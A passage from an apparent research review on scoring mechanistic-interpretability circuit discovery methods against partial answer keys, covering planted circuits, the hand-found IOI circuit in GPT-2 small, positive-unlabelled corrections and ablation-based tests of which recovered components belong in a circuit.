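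Correcting with a bad estimate of the share of positives can be worse than not correcting at all. *Recovering True Classifier Performance* estimated this share with AlphaMax, an algorithm based on *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (Jain and White, 2016). On a data set about bank customers, the true AUC was 0.884 and the uncorrected one was off by 0.042. Correcting with the true share reduced the error to 0.007, but correcting with AlphaMax's estimate increased it to between 0.088 and 0.115, depending on the conversion. Corrections based on estimates did help overall across the data sets, but they could still increase the error in an individual case, such as a planted circuit.

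The alternative is to get |*T*| from somewhere else. Claesen and colleagues give the example of diabetes, where researchers can use published incidence rates to estimate roughly how many undiagnosed cases to expect. Circuits have no such statistics. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit are an incomplete count for one behaviour in one model, and the count would be different for neurons or edges. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) notes that most existing work on PU learning assumes random labelling, a known class prior, or both, so the difficulty is not unique to circuits.

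Other discovery methods run on the same planted model can provide some outside evidence. If a second method recovers eight of the ten planted parts with only 20 components, the circuit has at most 20/0.8, or 25, components, and the first method's precision is at most 0.67. These limits are rough because there are only ten planted parts. Experimenters could also check some of the unlabelled components directly. Failing that, it seems best to report precision as a function of the circuit's unknown size, |*T*|. In the running example, precision is 0.027 × |*T*|, and readers can substitute their own estimate of |*T*|.

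### A substitute for F1

Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Substituting the formula for precision gives a simpler expression:

F1 = 2 × recall × |*T*| / (|*S*| + |*T*|)

The unknown |*T*| is still there, so F1 cannot be computed either. Lee and Liu (2003), in *Learning with Positive and Unlabeled Examples Using Weighted Logistic Regression*, found a related quantity that can. From precision = recall × |*T*| / |*S*|, they multiply both sides by recall and divide by the class prior, |*T*| / *N*:

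precision × recall / (|*T*| / *N*) = recall² / (|*S*| / *N*)

The right-hand side contains only known quantities: the square of the recall, divided by the share of the model that the method selects. This equals the recall multiplied by the enrichment. The running example scores 0.64/0.19, or 3.3. The class prior on the left-hand side is the same for all methods tested on one planted model, so the score ranks them by precision × recall.

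Lee and Liu tested their score by using it to choose among four settings of a text classifier. They hid 0%, 30% or 70% of the positives at random and averaged the results over 20 newsgroup topics. The best settings had average F1 values of 0.763, 0.757 and 0.675, respectively. The settings chosen with their score did nearly as well, with 0.762, 0.754 and 0.659. Those chosen with a competing criterion, the sum of the two error rates, did worse, with 0.708, 0.646 and 0.619.

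The score does not tell anyone how good a method is. It is 3.3 in the running example whether the circuit has 15 components and F1 is 0.53, or 25 components and F1 is 0.73. Scores from different planted models are not comparable, since the class priors may differ. And even on one model, the score can order methods differently from F1. Consider a method that returns 25 components with six planted parts, and another that returns ten with four planted parts:

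| Measure | 25 components, 6 planted | 10 components, 4 planted |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Liu's score | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| F1 if the circuit is only the planted parts | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| F1 if the circuit has 15 components | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| F1 if the circuit has 25 components | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The score always ranks the shorter list higher. F1 ranks the longer one higher if the circuit has more than 20 components, so the correct order by F1 is unknown when the circuit's full size is unknown. The row for a circuit of only the planted parts shows the result of computing F1 directly from a partial key. Computing it this way favours short lists, which is a problem in other fields too. In *From Lazy to Prolific* (2024), a study of systems that suggest keyphrases, one system had the highest F1 on a sparsely labelled test partly because it returned about three phrases when asked for ten.

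*Estimating the F1 score for learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Tabatabaei, Klein and Hoogendoorn, 2021) estimates F1 from a guess at the unknown fraction of positives that is labelled, which here would be |*K*| / |*T*|. The estimates were significantly closer to the true F1 than Lee and Liu's score was, even when the guesses were quite far off. This is a reason to report F1 for a plausible range of circuit sizes, provided the range is stated.

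Lee and Liu's score can also help choose a cutoff. *Feature selection based on cluster assumption in PU learning* (2025) works out when adding a group of items raises a score of this form. In the running example, finding a ninth planted part raises the score if the method adds at most seven components to reach it, whereas the planted share rises only if the method adds at most three. Lee and Liu's score therefore penalizes long lists less than the planted share does, though it still falls whenever the method adds an unlabelled component without finding another planted part.

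### Ranking methods without knowing their precision

Suppose that two methods each recover 30 components from the same model, and that one finds eight planted parts and the other six. Under the selected-at-random assumption, the ratio of their precisions is

(0.8 × |*T*| / 30) ÷ (0.6 × |*T*| / 30) = 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33

When two selections are the same size, both that size and the unknown |*T*| cancel from the ratio of precisions. The first method is therefore a third more precise than the second whether the circuit has 15 components or 25. When the sizes differ, |*T*| still cancels and the ratio of precisions equals the ratio of planted shares, but the more precise method may have the lower recall. This cannot happen with equal sizes, because precision, recall and F1 all rise with the number of correct components and so rank the methods in the same order. Accuracy, the share of all components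 that a method classifies correctly, also gives that order. With unequal sizes, Wang, Wu and colleagues' way of ranking by accuracy requires the class prior.

Seth and colleagues compared methods at equal size by taking each method's top 15 nodes on IOI. If their reference list of 15 heads were a random sample of the full circuit, EAP-IG, which found nine of the listed heads, would be 1.8 times as precise as IBCircuit, which found five. But a fixed size can be unfair to methods that normally choose their own. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's poor result to converting its variable-size edge set into a fixed number of nodes rather than to its underlying search.

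A small difference in recall is also weak evidence that one method is better. If the method that found six planted parts found one that the other missed, and missed three that the other found, only those four parts distinguish the methods. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least as uneven as three to one with probability 0.63. Experimenters would need many plantings before they could trust the ranking.

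More plantings do not help if one method has a particular talent for planted parts. Let the circuit have 25 components, ten planted and 15 that were already in the host, and let two methods return 30 components each:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted parts found | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Host components of the circuit found | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Recall on planted parts | 0.90 | 0.60 |
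| Precision estimated from that recall | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| True precision | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| True recall | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Method A scores better on every measure that the partial key allows, even though it does worse when measured against the full circuit. This could happen, for example, if training left the planted parts with unusually large weights that one method picks up more easily than the other. The numbers are invented, but discovery methods do differ in which parts of a circuit they find. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, earlier work on IOI found that different combinations of method and metric detect different incomplete subsets of the heads, and that none recovers the full known circuit.

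Method A finds three more planted components than method B, but B could match A's total by finding three hidden components that A misses. Unless we assume that the components in the partial key were selected at random, we can be certain from the key alone that A is better only if the circuit has at most two hidden components.

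## Do planted parts stand in fairly for the unknown ones?

In the running example, the selected-at-random assumption gave a precision of 0.67 for a circuit of 25 components. If the method found only 6 of the 15 components already in the host, the true precision is 14/30, or 0.47.

Planted parts are not a random sample of the circuit, because the experimenters choose which components to train. Chang and colleagues chose their neurons at random in the INJ benchmark, but from all the MLP neurons in the model rather than from the members of a circuit. The selected-at-random assumption is therefore false as a description of how the planted parts were chosen. However, the estimates need only the weaker assumption that the method finds planted and unknown parts equally often. This could still hold, depending on how the two kinds of component differ.

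### How planted parts may differ

Planted parts probably have stronger effects than most parts of a natural circuit, which raises recall. Some evidence comes from the INJ benchmark, although it tests for stored text rather than circuits. Chang and colleagues trained either 1% or 0.1% of the neurons to the same loss, so each neuron had to contribute more when there were fewer. On GPT-2 small, IG's layer-by-layer recall was 20.5% with 1% planted and 53.5% with 0.1% planted, even though chance recall was ten times lower with 0.1%. When methods selected neurons from the whole model, recall at the smallest budget was higher with fewer planted neurons in 18 of 19 combinations of model and method.

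Natural mechanisms may be more spread out than planted ones. Boglioni and colleagues, who plant personal data in chosen weights, concede that ordinary models may not store memories in very localized places. They also exclude failed plantings from the benchmark by keeping only the profiles that the model can recite after training.

Planted weights may also be unusual. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. The average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text often revealed the topic of the training. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed this trace. Tracr-Injection also trains on ordinary text, as do Boglioni and colleagues, who could barely detect their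 planting from the weights. The INJ plantings did not mix in ordinary text.

The effect of such a trace on recall depends on the discovery method. If a planted component adds the same vector on every prompt, zero ablation removes that vector and the component looks more important, which raises recall. Patching between two prompts leaves the vector in place, so the vector doesn't make the component look more important. Unusual weights can also lower recall. The very small gradients in InterpBench may have done this for gradient methods.

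Where experimenters plant parts can raise or lower recall, because discovery methods select some types of component more than others. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the circuits that EAP-IG finds in two Gemma-2 models consist almost entirely of MLP layers (93.5% and 98.5%). Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP layers and 208 heads. A method that selects 23 components, 22 of them MLP layers, would find about 85% of any parts planted in MLP layers, whatever those parts did, but almost none of those planted in heads.

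Many plantings also cover only one stage of the computation. The INJ key covers only storage. Boglioni and colleagues planted nothing in the last two layers, then trained those layers to answer questions, so the key omits whatever they do to turn a stored phone number into an answer. A key like this raises recall for methods that find storage more easily than read-out, and lowers it for methods with the opposite strength. In the IOI circuit, for example, denoising misses nearly all the early heads that detect a repeated name, so its recall would be very low on a key made of those heads and very high on a key made of Name Movers.

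Finally, a planted part has never done its new job for other behaviours, whereas natural components often serve many. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracted circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. Components that matter for almost every task are easy to find on any of them. Planted heads and MLP layers lack this shared use, so recall is probably lower on them than on the unknown parts. The difference in recall should be smaller for individual neurons, because the neuron circuits overlapped only between closely related tasks.

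However, some of this sharing may come from the discovery method. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components, on average. Circuits for the *same* task from EAP-IG and another method, relevance patching, shared only 23%.

We don't know how to correct scores for the combined effect of these differences. The best documented difference is that planted parts have stronger effects, so it seems wise to suspect that recall on them is too high, but it could easily be too low for a particular method and planting. Rankings of methods may be more reliable than the scores themselves, since Chang and colleagues found broadly the same order for five methods on planted and natural memories.

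### Writing a behaviour into a place

Planted parts might be more natural if they were placed where the model would have developed them. Two studies of editing suggest that this is hard to do, and that successfully planting a part is not evidence that it is in the right place.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the place where a fact appears to be stored is also the best place to change it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model lost the answer, then restored the original activations of a few neighbouring MLP layers and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. To change the fact, they used ROME, an editing method that rewrites the output weights of one MLP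 layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

The tracing effect was a poor predictor of edit success, although the two should rise together if edits work best where the model stores the fact. Their correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

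Part of the reason may be that success varied little, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. But success varied more when they tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and the tracing effect still explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. They suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

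Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, compared a supposed location with random ones. Earlier work had picked 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B because their activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to each head's output made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that the same kind of edit had much less effect at random heads, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

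However, the fixed vectors came from the same activations used to pick the heads, so the test favoured those heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. With these edits, 16 random heads often did as well as the 16 chosen ones, and both sets came close to matching fine-tuning across all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them, none of which had stood out in the original search, were about as effective.

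The single-head edits are not fully local, because Wang and Veitch restricted where an edit writes, but its strength could depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the same layer. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who takes a successful edit as proof of location.

The same reasoning applies to planting, because a behaviour can be planted somewhere even if ordinary training would never put it there, as with the randomly chosen neurons in the INJ benchmark. The answer key is still correct for the planted model, but it doesn't show which layers or types of component a natural mechanism would use, or how many.

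An algorithm with several steps may fit in fewer places in a model than a single fact or a tendency to be truthful, because its early steps have to come before its late ones. But most algorithms would probably still fit in many places. Experimenters could plant the algorithm where a discovery method suggests, but that would make the answer key circular, like one made by activation patching.

### Reweighting recall

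If planted parts over-represent some kinds of component, one can give the under-represented kinds more weight. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) introduced an assumption for this purpose, called "selected at random" (SAR). It is weaker than SCAR, the assumption discussed so far, because it lets the chance of being labelled depend on an example's known properties. For instance, Bekker and Davis point out that patients with severe symptoms are more likely to see a doctor, so diagnosed patients are not typical of everyone with the disease.

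Let *e*(*x*), the propensity score, be the probability that a circuit component with properties *x* is in the key. Bekker and Davis show that labelled positives over-represent each kind of example in proportion to its propensity score. Giving each planted part a weight of 1/*e*(*x*) undoes this:

reweighted recall = (sum of 1/*e*(*x*) over the planted parts found) ÷ (sum of 1/*e*(*x*) over all planted parts)

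Suppose the circuit has 15 components in the early layers of GPT-2 small and 10 in the late layers, and the experimenters planted parts mostly in the late layers.

| | Early layers | Late layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit components | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Planted parts | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Propensity score, *e* | 0.13 | 0.80 | |
| Weight of each planted part, 1/*e* | 7.5 | 1.25 | |
| Planted parts found | 1 | 7 | 8 |
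| Weighted hits | 7.5 | 8.75 | 16.25 |

Plain recall is 8/10. The weights of all ten parts add up to 25, so reweighted recall is 16.25/25, or 0.65. Since estimated precision is proportional to recall, it falls from 0.67 to 0.54.

The correction makes the estimate much noisier, because the two early parts now carry 60% of the weight. If the method had found both early parts and six of the late ones, reweighted recall would be 0.90. If it had found all eight late parts and neither early one, reweighted recall would be 0.40. Plain recall is 0.8 in both cases, the same as for the actual result. The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, or 625/125, so the ten parts give only about as much precision as five equally weighted ones.

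The propensity scores are also hard to get. The example assumes that 15 of the circuit's components are in early layers, a kind of fact that a partial key leaves out. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* estimates the scores from data and gets better classifiers than under SCAR, but ten planted parts are far too few for that. Without the scores, experimenters can still report recall separately for each group. In the example, recall is 0.50 for early layers and 0.875 for late ones. Apart from sampling error, the reweighted figure must lie between these two values, whatever share of the circuit is in early layers.

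Reweighting also assumes that planted and unknown parts within a group are equally easy to find. If planted parts in early layers have stronger effects than the host's own parts there, correcting for depth will not help. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) warns that modelling becomes impossible when labelling depends on properties missing from the data. A component's history of serving other behaviours could easily be such a property. If the experimenters planted nothing in the attention heads, as in the INJ benchmark, there are no planted heads to reweight. Planting parts in every layer and type of component from the start is therefore better than correcting for the gaps afterwards.

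### Hiding part of a complete key

The assumption can also be tested directly on models whose whole circuit is known, such as those in InterpBench:

1. Run a discovery method and compute its true recall and precision from the complete key.
2. Hide most of the key, leaving only a few components visible.
3. Compute recall on the visible components and use it to estimate precision.
4. Compare the estimates with the true values, over many models and methods.

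If the experimenters hide components at random, the selected-at-random assumption holds by construction, and the estimates will be right on average. That would check only the arithmetic and how precise an estimate from ten visible parts can be. To test whether planted parts are a fair substitute, the experimenters have to imitate the bias of a planting, for example by leaving visible only the components with the largest effects, only the MLP layers, or only one stage of the program. The gap between partial and full recall would then show how much each bias affects the estimates and whether it changes the ranking of methods.

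No published study seems to have done this for circuits as of December 2026, although *SynCoTrain* did something similar for crystals. In the nearest work, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took known circuits for 14 tasks, ten of them from InterpBench, and replaced between one component and 75% of each circuit with components from outside it. They used the altered circuits to test faithfulness scores and hid no part of the key. The altered circuits would also suit this check, since one with a fifth of its components replaced has a recall and precision of 0.8 by construction. However, its misses are random, unlike those of a real method. Geng and colleagues also collected circuits from four discovery methods, which would make a harder test.

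The experiment seems to need little new work, because the models, keys and methods already exist. Its main weakness is that the visible and hidden components of an InterpBench model learned their roles together, whereas in a planted host the visible ones come from planting and the hidden ones from pretraining. A partial score could therefore predict the full score in InterpBench but not in the host. A closer imitation would be to train a small model with a complete key, then plant a further mechanism that uses the existing circuit, and leave only the new parts visible. The experimenters would have to keep the strictness loss on during the second round of training, or the key would no longer be complete.

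## What goes wrong when a circuit found by hand is treated as complete?

Few papers score discovery methods on planted parts. Most tests on real language models use circuits that researchers worked out by hand, most often the IOI circuit. These circuits are also partial answer keys, because nobody has shown that the components outside them do nothing. Many papers still count it as an error when a method selects any component outside them.

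### How published circuits became answer keys

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, along with a way of scoring circuit discovery that later work followed. They tested each method on two Tracr models and on published circuits for three language model behaviours: IOI, completing the documentation of a Python function (docstring), and naming a year later than a given one (Greater-Than). They counted every edge outside the published circuit as a negative, ran each method at many thresholds and plotted the ROC curve.

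The published circuits did not specify every edge, so Conmy and colleagues had to fill in the rest. For IOI, Wang and colleagues' diagram links classes of heads. Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in a linked class, and added all the connections between these heads and the MLP layers. This gave 1,041 positive edges, and the other 31,882 edges in their version of the graph counted as negatives. For Greater-Than, including every early connection to certain heads would have more than doubled the number of positive edges, so they compromised by including only the connections from early MLP layers.

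They warned that the published circuits probably contain extraneous edges and miss important ones, but later papers still scored methods against them. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* uses the same three language-model circuits "as a ground truth" and ranks EAP above ACDC because it had the higher AUC on two of them, although the paper's limitations section says that human-found circuits are imperfect. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also labels the published IOI circuit "ground-truth". A review from July 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, still says that ACDC rediscovered "complete circuits" for IOI and Greater-Than.

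The IOI answer key differs between papers. Conmy and colleagues used all 26 heads and the MLP layers, and Seth and colleagues used 15 heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists 18, the number left after removing the eight backup heads. Finding the backup heads would raise a method's score against the first list and lower it against the third.

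### What an omission costs

Suppose the true circuit has 25 of GPT-2 small's 156 components, and researchers have found 20 of them by hand. Two methods each return 20 components.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed components found | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Unlisted circuit components found | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Components outside the circuit | 0 | 2 |
| Precision against the list | 0.80 | 0.90 |
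| True precision | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Recall against the list | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| True recall | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Every component Method A reports is in the true circuit, but scoring against the hand-found list counts four of them as false positives. Method B misses the same components the researchers missed and reports two that do nothing, yet it scores higher than Method A on both measures.

Researchers usually miss a component for a reason. It may have little effect when they ablate it alone, or matter only on rare prompts. A method that is better than the researchers at finding such components gets a lower score for it, because components missing from the list are counted as negatives. If the listed components were a random sample of the circuit, this mislabeling would lower every method's AUC without changing how the methods rank.

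The hand-found docstring circuit has eight attention heads in a small four-layer model. ACDC also found head 0 in layer 1, which the circuit's original researchers later added because it improved performance. When scored against the original list, this head counts as a false positive. The original list also includes two heads that play no part on the prompts used for testing. Conmy and colleagues left those two out of their reference circuit, but *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) later used all eight original heads.

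One of ACDC's docstring circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour better than the hand-found heads did. It had 98 edges, while the eight heads with all their connections had 464. Its predictions were closer to the full model's (a KL divergence of 0.67 instead of 0.83), and on average it favoured the right answer, which the eight heads did not. This is a reason to doubt a score that treats the hand-found heads as the true circuit, though it doesn't prove that all 98 edges are correct.

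Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI at a low threshold and got 443 edges, which involved several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed, such as head 2 in layer 9 and head 11 in layer 11. Conmy and colleagues called these heads extraneous. They may be right, but Wang and colleagues' list is incomplete, so a head's absence from it is weak evidence that the head is extraneous.

### Additions to the IOI circuit

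Wang and colleagues note in their introduction that their circuit fails the most challenging tests, and they never presented it as complete. The most detailed addition so far comes from Zhang and colleagues, who looked at the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

The model picks the wrong name on about 0.9% of IOI prompts. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit agrees with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right but reproduces only 15.2% of its errors. On the other errors, the circuit picks the right name, so something outside the circuit must be pushing the model towards the wrong one.

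Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions to the circuit, each one head at one token position, and selected 63. They then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model gets wrong. The larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of these errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement with the model on the other prompts fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the circuit's output towards the wrong name, with the same drop in agreement, reproduced 20.4%.

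They traced two ways in which the additions work:

- Some carry information about the object in the sentence, such as the bone in "gave a bone to", and this changes what the S-Inhibition heads tell the Name Movers to ignore. There were 137 newly reproduced errors. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information from the object word with what "snack" would have supplied, the circuit gave the right name on 107 of them.
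- Five first-layer heads act at the position of the correct name and change how later heads retrieve it. Three of them are not among the 26 heads at all. The other two are on the list as Duplicate Token heads, but at a different position.

Whether these additions belong to the IOI circuit depends on which behaviour the circuit is meant to cover. One could leave them out if the behaviour is getting the answer right, but they belong if it is how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, because they affect that choice. The second reading seems better for a circuit that is supposed to explain the model, although the evidence comes from a small share of prompts. Under either reading, the usual scoring would count the three new heads as false positives if a discovery method found them.

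Other work has revised explanations of what the listed heads do. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in a larger model with minor differences, and argues that part of it is a general procedure for copying one item from a list of options. Haklay and colleagues examined a head in another model's IOI circuit that earlier researchers had labelled a previous-token head. In 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. These results leave the list of components unchanged, but show that a published account can misdescribe components it correctly includes.

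### A key is correct only for its own ablation

A hand-found circuit also depends on how the researchers removed the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in such an experiment, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to replace them with, and at which token positions. No two of the seven earlier studies it reviews made the same choices.

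The choice of ablation method can change a circuit's score. Wang and colleagues got 87% for the IOI circuit by replacing the outputs of the heads outside it with their averages. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the *edges* outside it at the specified token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Using values from single prompts instead of averages gave lower scores. If Wang and colleagues had used a different test, they might have settled on a different circuit.

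In the Tracr model that computes the fraction of x's, one edge looks useless or essential depending on the type of ablation. The edge carries information from the input to the attention head that does the averaging, and the head uses only the tokens' positions from it. Positions are the same in every prompt, so swapping in the edge's value from another prompt changes nothing. Setting the value to zero removes the position information that the head needs.

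Conmy and colleagues included this edge in their key, which suits zero ablation, but the methods in their main test searched by swapping activations between prompts. With swaps, ACDC had an AUC of only 0.68 on this model and 0.20 on another Tracr model, which reverses lists. With zero ablation, it recovered both circuits perfectly. Miller and colleagues kept the swaps but removed from the keys the edges that only zero ablation requires, and made all the methods work on edges. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly, so the earlier errors had come from the mismatch between the keys and the swaps.

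For IOI, Wang and colleagues ablated components by replacing their activations with averages over prompts with three unrelated names. These averages preserve what those prompts have in common, including the signal that the next word should be a name, so the reference circuit excludes by design the components that produce this signal. A researcher who wants to include them should use zero ablation, as Miller and colleagues point out, but would then need a different reference circuit.

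The mismatch can also change which method looks best. When Conmy and colleagues swapped values between prompts, ACDC had the highest AUC on IOI (0.87), ahead of a learned mask (0.82) and a gradient-based importance score (0.79). When they used zero ablation instead and scored against the same hand-found circuit, the importance score stayed at 0.79, but ACDC fell to 0.54 and the learned mask to 0.49. Those last two scores are close to what a random ranking would get. Some of this drop may come from the damage zero ablation does to unrelated computations.

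Planted keys have the same limitation, but the experimenter chose which differences between prompts to train on and can tell people using the methods which ablation to apply.

### When the key and the method share blind spots

Wang and colleagues found most of their circuit by path patching, which replaces a head's output with its value on another prompt, but only along chosen paths through the model. ACDC automates the same kind of search. Conmy and colleagues write that it follows the manual procedure of starting at the output, testing the incoming edges and moving back to their sources. EAP approximates the same patching with gradients. Agreement between these methods and the hand-found circuit may therefore mean that both found the true circuit, or that both missed the same parts of it.

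At a fairly strict threshold, ACDC returned nine IOI heads, all of them on the published list. That is a good result, but it partly compares two versions of the same technique, patching. A component that patching tends to miss would probably be absent from both lists, and ACDC would be scored as correct for omitting it.

The circularity is only partial. Wang and colleagues also studied attention patterns, and they found the backup heads by ablating several heads together. ACDC has difficulty recovering the Negative Name Movers, so the key contains components that a simple patching search misses. EAP scored higher than ACDC on two of the three tasks even though its edge scores were only weakly related to the true patching effects on docstring prompts (R² = 0.27). A method's score against the key evidently doesn't depend only on how closely it imitates patching.

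Discovery systems built on language models bring another kind of circularity, because the published circuit may be in the model's training data. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, to explain the roles of components in six published circuits. The model showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one circuit, and it could guess others from superficial cues. An agent that searches for components could similarly recall the 26 IOI heads instead of discovering them.

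### Scoring without assuming completeness

Hsu and colleagues call hand-found circuits an imperfect reference standard but still rank methods by AUC against them. Their own method, contextual decomposition, averages 97% over the three usual tasks. They attribute its advantage to the negative and backup heads, which it finds more easily than other methods do. That is a strength if those heads belong in the reference circuit, but the backup heads would have counted as errors against a list like the one with 18 heads.

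Because the circuit found by hand is a weak answer key, they added a test that doesn't use it, comparing the faithfulness of their circuits with that of random circuits of various sizes. For IOI and Greater-Than, their circuits were more faithful than at least 80% of the random ones, even when the random ones contained about 60% of the model. This rules out luck as an explanation, but it doesn't show whether any particular component belongs in the circuit.

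*MechRL* uses published circuits more cautiously. It trains an agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small until a small, faithful circuit remains, then applies the agent to behaviours not seen in training. For six of these, earlier researchers had named some of the components, and the paper reports how many of them the agent's circuit contains: 7 of 7 for gendered pronouns, 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement, 7 of 8 for acronyms, and all of them for the other three. It reports no precision against the published lists, so the agent is not penalized for finding a component that earlier researchers missed.

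The paper uses separate tests of necessity and specificity instead of precision. The agent's circuits passed both tests. Faithfulness was close to zero after ablating the circuit (necessity) and after replacing it with a random one of the same size (specificity).

However, the paper gives no chance level for the recovery figures. The circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, enough to touch most of the model's nodes. If a circuit touched 130 of the 156 nodes, a random choice of 130 would include all seven gendered-pronoun components 27% of the time. The specificity test measures the faithfulness of random circuits, not how many named components they contain, so it doesn't provide a chance level either.

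The recovered components are also less independent confirmation than *MechRL* takes them to be. People found them without using the agent's reward, but those people relied largely on ablation, the reward is itself an ablation score, and the agent searches only the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest.

### What planting adds and what it gives up

Planting a circuit in a model can give the answer key the independence that a hand-found circuit lacks, if experimenters choose the components before training. The key can then include components that patching tends to miss, and a patching method that misses them scores lower. An agent also can't have read about the circuit if experimenters planted it after the agent's developers collected its training data.

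Planted circuits are less natural than circuits that arise in ordinary training. The IOI circuit arose that way, and it has features that few experimenters would have thought to plant, such as heads that lower the right answer's logit and heads that help mainly when others fail. A method could do well on a tidy planted algorithm and still miss all of these features.

It therefore makes sense to score methods against both hand-found and planted components, and to treat both answer keys as partial. Researchers can report recall on the hand-found components, along with the budget, the ablation and the chance level, and leave unlisted components unlabelled. This recall is probably too high for methods based on patching, because researchers found the listed components in much the same way. If one method beats another on both keys, the result is more convincing than either comparison alone, since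 the keys have different faults.

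## What is a recovered component that was not planted?

In the running example, the method recovers 22 components that the experimenters did not plant. A method can select such a component for several reasons, and whether it counts as an error depends partly on the definition of a circuit. Experimenters can't settle this from the answer key, but they can learn a lot about each component by ablating it and by examining the host as it was before planting.

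### Six kinds of unplanted component

An unplanted component in the recovered set may be:

- A feeder or reader, meaning a host component that supplies the planted parts with information or turns their output into a prediction.
- A backup, which takes over when other components fail.
- A general component, which many tasks need. The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small is a good example.
- Part of an older route, by which the host could already do some of the task before planting.
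- An attribution error. Fast methods only estimate a component's effect, and the estimate can be large when the real effect is close to zero.
- A product of the setup, which matters only under the chosen ablation or on the chosen prompts.

These kinds can overlap. A head that feeds the planted parts may do the same job for dozens of other tasks.

Researchers use "circuit" in at least three senses. It can mean every component the behaviour depends on, every component specific to the behaviour, or the smallest set of components that reproduces it. The same component can be correct in one sense and a false positive in another.

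| Kind | Everything needed | Everything specific | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder or reader | Correct | Correct unless other tasks use it too | Correct |
| Backup | False positive | Correct if it backs up only this behaviour | False positive |
| General component | Correct | False positive | Correct |
| Older route | Correct if it still contributes | Correct | False positive if the planted route is enough |
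| Attribution error | False positive | False positive | False positive |
| Product of the setup | False positive outside that setup | False positive outside that setup | False positive outside that setup |

People who want to remove a behaviour without harming the rest of the model need the specific components, while those who want a compact explanation will prefer the smallest sufficient set. Either choice is reasonable, but experimenters should make it before running a method, because it can change which method looks more precise.

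### Ablation within the circuit

The most direct test is to run the 30 recovered components alone and then ablate one of the 22 as well. If the output doesn't change, the circuit does not need that component. But almost any ablation changes the output a little, so one has to decide how small a change to ignore.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed a way to decide this for edges. Their minimality test compares each edge of a circuit with edges that probably do not matter:

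1. Add a random path from the input to the output, so that the circuit gains at least one new edge.
2. Remove one of the new edges and record how much the circuit's score changes.
3. Repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times to get a reference distribution.
4. Remove an edge of the original circuit and compare the change with that distribution.

The test's null hypothesis is that the edge matters, meaning that its effect exceeds more than 90% of the reference effects. The test calls the edge unnecessary only if it rejects this hypothesis at a 5% significance level divided by the number of edges tested, so borderline edges stay in the circuit. A circuit fails if any of its edges is called unnecessary.

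Shi and colleagues added two other strict tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts. In the independence test, they remove the circuit and check whether the remaining model's scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's. They applied all three tests to two compiled Tracr circuits and four circuits from trained models, including an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

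| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
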